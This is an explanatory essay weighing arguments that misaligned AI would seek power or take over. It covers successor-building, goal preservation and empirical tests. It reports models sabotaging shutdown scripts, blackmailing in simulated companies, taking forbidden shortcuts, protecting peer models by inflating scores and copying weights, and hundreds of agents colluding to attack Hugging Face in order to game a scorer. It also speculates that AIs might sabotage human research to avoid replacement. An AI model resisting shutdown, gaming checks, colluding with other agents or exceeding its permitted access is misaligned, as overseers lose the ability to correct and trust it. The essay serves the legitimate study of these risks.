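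In his example, an AI that makes paperclips builds a stronger AI to collect steel for it. The steel collector starts to take apart the hardware the paperclip AI runs on. When the paperclip AI tries to switch it off, the steel collector protects itself by destroying its maker.

If the paperclip AI values only the paperclips it makes itself and gives its successor a copy of that goal, the successor will value only the paperclips the successor makes, and the two will compete for metal. The AI could avoid this by training the successor on a shared reward that goes up when either of them makes a paperclip.

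Salib thinks this could fail too, because an AI may not have learned to value what its training rewarded. An AI rewarded for making paperclips might have come to value bending metal into the right shape. Its successor might discover that casting paperclips is more efficient, and come to value casting. The first AI would see this as a disaster, even though the successor would make more paperclips. To pass on its real goal, the first AI would have to find that goal among billions of parameters, which people don't yet know how to do either.

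### Copies, tools, training and new systems

An AI can become more capable in several ways, and some put its goal at much more risk than others.

| Method | What happens to the goal | What could go wrong for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Running more copies | Each copy starts with the same goal | The copies compete, or behave badly as a group |
| Adding tools or faster hardware | The goal stays as it was | People notice, or much faster thinking changes the AI's priorities |
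| Training itself further | The goal may change | The new version wants something else and won't change back |
| Building a new system | The AI has to instil the goal from scratch | The successor is more capable and has a different goal |

Salib sees problems even if an AI makes exact copies of itself. Companies and governments often act against the goals of the people in them, and a large group of AIs might do the same. He also expects an AI's goal to be about what that AI itself does, because developers reward an AI for its own actions and not for those of others. For example, an AI that wants to bend as much metal as possible itself gains nothing from a copy that wants to bend the metal instead.

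Rewarding an AI for its own work doesn't guarantee that it will care who does the work. Two copies of an AI that wants a disease cured, for example, would be allies. An AI worried about its copies could also forbid them to copy themselves, and delete each one once its task is done.

Tools are safer still, because an AI that starts using a search engine, or trains a narrow system to design proteins, hasn't changed its goals. Salib accepts that faster hardware is also fairly low-risk, but points out that the AI might have to build a chip factory, which people would be more likely to notice, and that speed alone might change its priorities. For example, a simulated human brain running at very high speed would find it hard to deal with objects because the world would seem so slow.

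Further training is riskier because it changes the AI's weights, which could change its goal. A backup may not help, since a version with a new goal would have no reason to restore the old version. The original AI would need to keep control of the new version while testing it, and a smarter version might fake its test results.

Salib therefore has a good case against retraining or building a new system, but a much weaker one against making copies or tools. Copies and tools might be enough for a takeover, since Karnofsky's argument requires only a very large number of AIs with roughly human skills. One commenter on *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively* expects an AI to be able to take over before it knows how to build a stronger AI with exactly its own values, and gives Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, as an example.

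### Would the AI see the risk in time?

An AI that doesn't realize its successor might have a different goal has no reason to avoid building one, and an AI that knows how to align its successor has little reason to. According to Salib, whether an AI builds a successor will therefore depend on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognizing the risk, improving AI, and aligning the improved version.

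He expects AI systems to be able to recognize the risk of improving AI before they can improve it, and to be able to improve it before they can solve alignment. To improve AI on purpose, a system has to understand that AIs have goals and that a better one might pursue them in unexpected ways, which is most of what it needs to recognize the risk. There also seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one with a particular goal. Human abilities follow the same pattern. Most people can follow the argument for AI risk, a few can improve the best systems, and nobody has solved alignment.

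Salib predicts that progress will therefore level off for a while when AIs reach roughly human ability, at least if the AIs can influence it. People would then have a chance to solve alignment before the AIs did. AIs would be more dangerous if they learned to align their successors before they could improve themselves, because nothing would make them pause. But he thinks this is likely only if alignment is easier than improving AI. People can already improve AI, so in that case they should soon solve alignment too.

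This reply assumes that alignment is about equally hard for people and AIs. Developers have to instil something like human values, or at least dependable obedience, but an AI with a simple goal has less to pass on. The AIs whose goals are furthest from ours might therefore find it easiest to build successors they can trust.

Recognizing a risk also doesn't stop everyone from taking it. Many researchers who fear advanced AI are still building it, partly because they expect their rivals to continue. Salib thinks AIs might cooperate better than people do. They might be able to show one another their code, and an AI could partly predict what an exact copy of itself would do. There might also be few AIs capable of the research. He suggests they might even hold back human researchers by corrupting their data and adding bugs to their code. They would have an extra reason to do this, since developers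 tend to stop running old models once they have better ones.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because AIs would need a great deal of power over people to stop every company from building a successor. An AI that expects its developers to replace it also gains little from cooperating, so c in the earlier decision rule is low and even a risky takeover attempt may be worthwhile. Fear of a successor could therefore lead an AI to attempt a takeover when it would otherwise have been content to wait.

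### Does a rational AI have to keep its goal?

Salib's argument assumes that an AI cares whether later systems pursue its present goal. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* gives the usual reason to expect this. An AI that aims to maximize its utility function would never knowingly change that function, because it would then stop maximizing the original.

Southan, Ward and Semler call their objection the timing problem. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing ends for good reasons). The argument for instrumental convergence relies on means-rationality, which they say does not require an agent to keep its goal.

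In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal after the first day unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. She doesn't press it. On the first day she has the goal and paints. On the second she stops painting, but she no longer has the goal. They conclude that Marian is never instrumentally irrational.

A critic answered that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because at that moment she wants a blue wall and can't get one unless she keeps the goal. Southan, Ward and Semler had anticipated this objection. They accept that it is normally irrational to throw away means one will need later, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because someone who abandons a goal fails to achieve it only after it has stopped being hers. The critic replied that it is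 irrational not to take the necessary means, and that Marian has already failed to take them on the first day.

Much of this dispute depends on what it is to have a goal. Suppose an AI can make 10 paperclips a day for ten days, or switch after the first day to wanting cakes and bake 10 of those a day instead. There are two ways it could compare these futures:

- It could judge every day by the goal it has now, and so maximize the sum of V₀(s_t). Here s_t is the state of the world on day t, and V₀ is the value that the AI's present goal gives to it. Keeping the goal is then worth 100, and switching is worth 10.
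- It could judge each day by the goal it will have on that day, and so maximize the sum of V_t(s_t). If a cake counts for as much under the new goal as a paperclip does under the old one, both futures are worth 100.

A commenter pointed out that if an AI wants to achieve whatever goal it has, it would want to give itself a very easy one straight away. An AI that wants a particular outcome protects its goal without a separate desire to do so. People are often like this. Gandhi cared about avoiding murder, so he would have resisted becoming someone who didn't.

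Southan says the argument doesn't depend on either formula and doesn't predict what AIs will do. He agrees that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and finds it plausible that AIs will have preferences that protect themselves. But he argues that this would be a fact about those preferences, not a requirement of rationality, so we couldn't assume it about a totally alien AI. The takeover argument needs only the weaker claim, because it concerns the systems people are likely to build.

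The timing problem also applies more to retraining than to building a separate system. An AI that retrains itself may no longer have its old goal when the results arrive, whereas an AI that builds a successor and keeps running still has its goal when the successor interferes with it.

If Southan and his co-authors are right about retraining, AIs may be more willing to improve themselves than Salib expects. An AI that doesn't mind losing its goal has less reason to avoid retraining itself, so the first AIs to retrain themselves might be the ones that care least about keeping their goals.

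### Successors the AI didn't choose to build

The AI may not get to decide whether to build its successor. Another commenter on *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively* expects developers to have AIs improve themselves once they are smart enough, and thinks this has in some ways already started. Salib also accepts that people could themselves push AI past human ability. A company that stopped would expect its competitors to carry on, and American companies make the same argument about China.

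If developers are going to replace an AI whatever it does, it loses the 0.2 chance of success it would have had by staying in place. Suppose a successor built without its interference would have a 1 per cent chance of sharing its goal, and secret interference would raise this to 5 per cent. If a successor that shares the goal again has a 0.9 chance of achieving it, interfering raises the chance of success from 0.009 to 0.045. Because 0.045 is less than 0.2, the AI would have refused to build a successor if it could have stayed in place, but now it has a reason to join the project. It might still hold back if its developers were likely to catch it.

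In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, an American company racing a Chinese rival orders Agent-4, its misaligned research AI, to build Agent-5 and make it follow the company's rules. Agent-4 makes Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 instead. Because its own goals are a tangle of competing drives, Agent-4 doesn't try to copy them and designs Agent-5 around the single aim of making the world safe for Agent-4.

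This partly avoids Salib's problem, because Agent-4 doesn't have to spell out everything it values. But it still has to make Agent-5 adopt the simpler aim. The story assumes Agent-4 understands AI systems well enough to do that, which is the ability Salib expects to come last.

A model can also pass on a trait without trying to. Cloud and colleagues reported an example in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then train a "student" model on those numbers. The student sometimes becomes obsessed with cats too, even though the training data contains no reference to them. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it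 in a small open model from the Qwen family.

If companies train new models on text from older ones, the new models might pick up a trait from the older ones even after the companies remove every suspicious sentence. The older model wouldn't need to understand its own goals or intend to pass them on.

But a fondness for cats that comes from an instruction is very different from a long-term goal. Cloud and colleagues also didn't find the effect when the teacher and student started from different base models, as an AI and its more capable successor often would. And *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. If this is right, the effect might not appear when a company trains all of a new model's weights. The paper focuses on open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose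 how its service for further training works.

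## What have tests and incidents shown so far?

Nobody has built an AI that could take over, so the evidence comes from weaker systems. Researchers have mostly tested language models in simulated offices and imagined emergencies, but in July 2026 a large group of AI agents attacked a real company.

The best evidence for instrumental convergence would be AI systems with very different goals all seeking the same kinds of power, without prompts that pushed them towards it, and doing so more as they became more capable. A model breaking a rule to finish the one task a user gave it is much weaker evidence. For example, a model that keeps its computer running to finish a quiz has an instrumental reason to avoid shutdown, but only until the quiz ends. One reader of the research on shutdown called this narrow instrumental convergence. The general kind would be a tendency, produced by training, to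 keep running whatever the task.

None of the tests so far shows whether most goals would give an AI reason to seek control over humanity. To find out, researchers would have to give many systems different final goals and offer each system a believable chance of taking control.

### Forbidden shortcuts in routine work

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models seven routine jobs on a simulated computer system. Each job had an approved procedure and a shortcut, which company policy usually forbade. In one job, a cloud service was about to run out of credits, and the model could request more or take them from another team without approval. In another, the machine the model was using was about to shut down, and the model could ask for more time or tamper with the shutdown controls. The prompt didn't point out the shortcut. A program checked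 the state of the system afterwards, so the results didn't depend on the model's explanation of its reasons.

The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or about 5 per cent. The researchers ran each job under eight conditions, with 210 runs per condition.

| Condition | Runs in which the model took the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, approved procedure available | 4 |
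| The same, but success is critical | 4 |
| Policy on the shortcut is vague | 14 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, approved procedure blocked | 37 |

The drop from 17 to 1 suggests the models took the shortcut because it was useful. This gives some support to the third premise of the takeover argument, that most misaligned goals favour power. But even when the models couldn't finish the job any other way, they took the forbidden shortcut less than a fifth of the time.

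The results also varied greatly between models. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro each took the shortcut in about 17 per cent of runs and together accounted for two-thirds of the cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. When the approved procedure left a service 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and stopped.

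Eagerness to finish the job explains most of this at least as well as a desire for power. In 74 of the 83 cases that the researchers confirmed from the records, the model had tried the approved procedure first. In a small follow-up, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the approved procedure was blocked. Reminding them of the policy cut this to 4, as did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no sign of coherent planning against users, and say evidence of this kind doesn't by itself establish convergence across final goals. None of the shortcuts involved building or recruiting another AI. The closest case was a model leaving hidden notes for its own later sessions.

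### Blackmail and threats of replacement

The UK AI Security Institute has run a much larger test of what makes models misbehave. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated settings. They varied 12 features of each setting independently, including whether the model had a stated goal, whether that goal conflicted with what people wanted, and whether someone planned to replace the model.

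Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) placed models in fictional companies and became well known because some of them resorted to blackmail. Later work adapted some of its settings. According to Anthropic's text, which *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces, models from every major provider it tested were sometimes willing to do serious harm when they faced obstacles to their goals. The harm included blackmail, corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could lead to someone's death. Anthropic attributed this behavior to deliberate strategic reasoning, not confusion, but knew of no similar case in real use at the time.

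Järviniemi and colleagues mostly studied milder misconduct, such as an office assistant hiding a message that recommends discontinuing it. In 92 per cent of the cases where a stated goal or a conflict with people clearly affected a model's behaviour, misconduct increased. Threats to the model had less consistent effects. More capable models were more sensitive to conflicts between their goals and people's, which was the clearest trend with capability.

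The details are less alarming than the trend itself, which seems to match what the takeover argument predicts. Some of the largest effects came from recent Claude models in a setting where a user asked them to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. The models often failed to send it because they stopped to ask the user for clarification. The researchers counted this as misconduct but acknowledge that strong disagreement may be a good reason to ask.

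It also made little difference whether the misconduct would work. A model that cares about the outcome should misbehave more when it would achieve something, so the researchers treat this as some evidence that the models weren't strongly driven by consequences. They add that the models may not have noticed whether the misconduct would work, because the settings presented this less prominently than the threats and conflicts. In *Instrumental Choices*, where usefulness did affect the models' behavior, it was probably easier to see what the shortcut would achieve.

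Tests like these can also mislead because serious misconduct is rare. The first versions of the institute's settings typically produced none, so the researchers had to change them until some appeared. Suppose a model misbehaves 5 per cent of the time whether or not anyone threatens it. A researcher writes 50 scenarios that contain a threat and runs each one 20 times. There is a slightly better than even chance that at least one scenario will produce misconduct in four or more of its runs (at least 20 per cent). If the researcher then removes the threat from that scenario and runs it again, the rate will probably fall back to about 5 per cent, and the threat will seem to have caused the misconduct. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by testing their changes on randomly chosen models and combinations of features.

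These experiments mainly support the second premise, that some systems will have goals their developers didn't intend, though a goal written into a prompt is different from one learned in training. The models may also have been playing a part in an obviously dramatic story, and the Claude 4.5 models often remarked that they might be in a test. None of the misconduct required building another AI, although in one setting it consisted of failing to report that an AI had tried to copy itself elsewhere. Järviniemi and colleagues say their work provides no direct evidence about instrumental convergence, because they had no explicit account of how the models make decisions. Their reasoning is close to Turner's argument that the available plans alone don't determine which one an AI will choose.

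### Resisting shutdown

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether models would let someone switch them off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes how a model worked through a series of questions and learned partway through that its next request for a question would run a shutdown script. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports that in more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish the task.

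The wording of the instructions made a large difference. Palisade's first write-up, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, compares a polite request to allow shutdown with a firm order and with an order that takes priority over all other instructions. Clearer instructions reduced resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models still often resisted.

Researchers at Google DeepMind then examined the written reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, concludes that the model was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. When the researchers told the model that allowing shutdown took priority, it stopped resisting.

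This is good evidence that Gemini had no strong general drive to survive, since such a drive should not vanish after one clarification. It explains less about the OpenAI models, which often resisted even when the instructions put shutdown first. One reader also doubted that the original instructions were very unclear. If someone tells you to take a maths quiz and to let another person take your pen, you would not normally hide it.

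The same reader thought even narrow resistance should worry people, because the reasoning behind it would apply to any goal a model had. They suggested testing models whose training, rather than their instructions, had given them a goal that conflicts with shutdown. That would test the takeover argument better than varying the prompt, especially if researchers repeated it with many different goals.

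*Revisiting the shutdown problem* separates the claim that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations from the claim that future systems will do so when the result would be an existential catastrophe. Palisade's results support the first claim but fall far short of supporting the second. The paper adds that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could well be evidence against widespread resistance.

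None of the models in these trials needed another AI's help to stay on. In other research, according to Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, some models protected other models by inflating their test scores, tampering with shutdown mechanisms and copying their weights to safety, often without an explicit incentive. This could matter for a takeover, because AI systems that protect one another would be harder to control. But if protecting another model doesn't help the first model achieve any of its goals, it isn't an example of instrumental convergence. The models may instead have learned the habit from human stories about loyalty.

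### Does training for success make models seek power?

If the takeover argument is right, the more developers train AI systems to succeed at tasks, the more those systems will seek power. In 2025, He and colleagues built a benchmark called InstrumentalEval to study this in language models. Its 76 tasks give a model the opportunity to express reasoning in favour of actions such as evading shutdown, hacking computers, copying itself, hiding unwanted behaviour or pretending to be aligned. Another model judges the answers.

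Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026, *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*) used the benchmark to follow one small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its later training. The model first learned to imitate good answers, then learned which of two answers people prefer. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, it practised problems with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding, and got a reward for each correct answer.

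| Stage of training | Share of answers with power-seeking or deceptive reasoning |
|---|---|
| After imitation | 25 per cent |
| After learning preferences | 38 per cent |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning | 46 per cent |
| Step 800 | 22 per cent |
| Final model | 12 per cent |

The final model gave such answers less than half as often as the model that had only learned to imitate. In a larger version of OLMo, the rate also fell, from 36 per cent to 22. More training for success therefore does not always lead to more power-seeking, at least for this family of models on this benchmark.

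However, the benchmark has few tasks, and one changed answer moves the rate by more than a percentage point. When Alparslan and colleagues used a second model as a judge, it agreed with the first about only 55 per cent of the answers at step 200, though it agreed about 88 per cent for the final model. They also limited the length of every response. If later versions of OLMo wrote longer chains of reasoning, the limit could have cut off some answers before any power-seeking appeared. (The paper doesn't suggest this explanation.)

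More importantly, gaining power barely helps with solving a mathematics problem. Training an agent to run a business for months would reward very different behaviour, and the OLMo results are weak evidence about the effects of such training. The benchmark includes tasks about a model copying itself, but these overall rates combine them with the other tasks, and a model that writes in favour of copying itself has not actually done so.

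### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack began as an evaluation in which OpenAI had tens of thousands of AI agents work on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each task requires an agent to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

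METR evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities. Two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They found that roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model. OpenAI says the models were running with reduced safeguards.

Some of the ExploitGym tasks were impossible because the specified weakness couldn't be exploited. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to trick the automatic scorer into passing them. METR judged that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 66 showed a broader interest in gaining shared equipment or login details. An AI system assigned these labels, and METR didn't have time to check them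 carefully. The agents attacked in case the scorer checked how they had found their answers, but OpenAI had never turned on such a check, so the attack was unnecessary.

This incident is more worrying than the laboratory results because nobody designed the situation to tempt the agents, and they broke into a real company's systems. They also gathered access they expected to be useful without knowing exactly how they would use it, much as the third premise predicts. But nearly all the agents came from one model and had the same kind of goal, so the incident can't show that different goals lead to the same behaviour. METR found little sign that the agents wanted to deceive people, and caring about a test score is very different from wanting to control humanity.

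The incident gives stronger support to the second premise. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely stopped them. METR found that only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did. This may be partly because their assigned work was already hacking. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had also trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. The agents may therefore have treated messages from other agents as instructions.

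OpenAI had launched all of the agents, and none of them built or trained a new AI. But recruiting other agents was essential to the scale of the attack. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and in a sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced back to it. Others persuaded agents near the end of their runs to try experiments that would probably ruin those agents' chances of passing. METR believes the group achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone.

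This looks more like Karnofsky's picture of a large population of AIs than like an AI that designs a stronger successor. Bostrom had already noted that software with many copies has little reason to protect any one of them, so the agents' willingness to end their own runs doesn't necessarily count against self-preservation. That willingness is harder to reconcile with Salib's expectation that an AI's goal will concern only what that AI does itself. METR saw agents help others when the helpers had nothing to gain, and it didn't notice any free riding. However, some of the agents that gave up their runs thought they had already lost their chance of a good score, so the sacrifice may have seemed small.

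The fifth premise is that misaligned systems could succeed against human resistance. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The contents page of OpenAI's technical report dates the first unexpected communication between agents to May. But during the days METR studied, the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer. Many stopped running suddenly on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't determine, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

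OpenAI reports that agents compromised more of its systems over the following week. METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't cover that period, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. The last two questions matter most for predicting a takeover.
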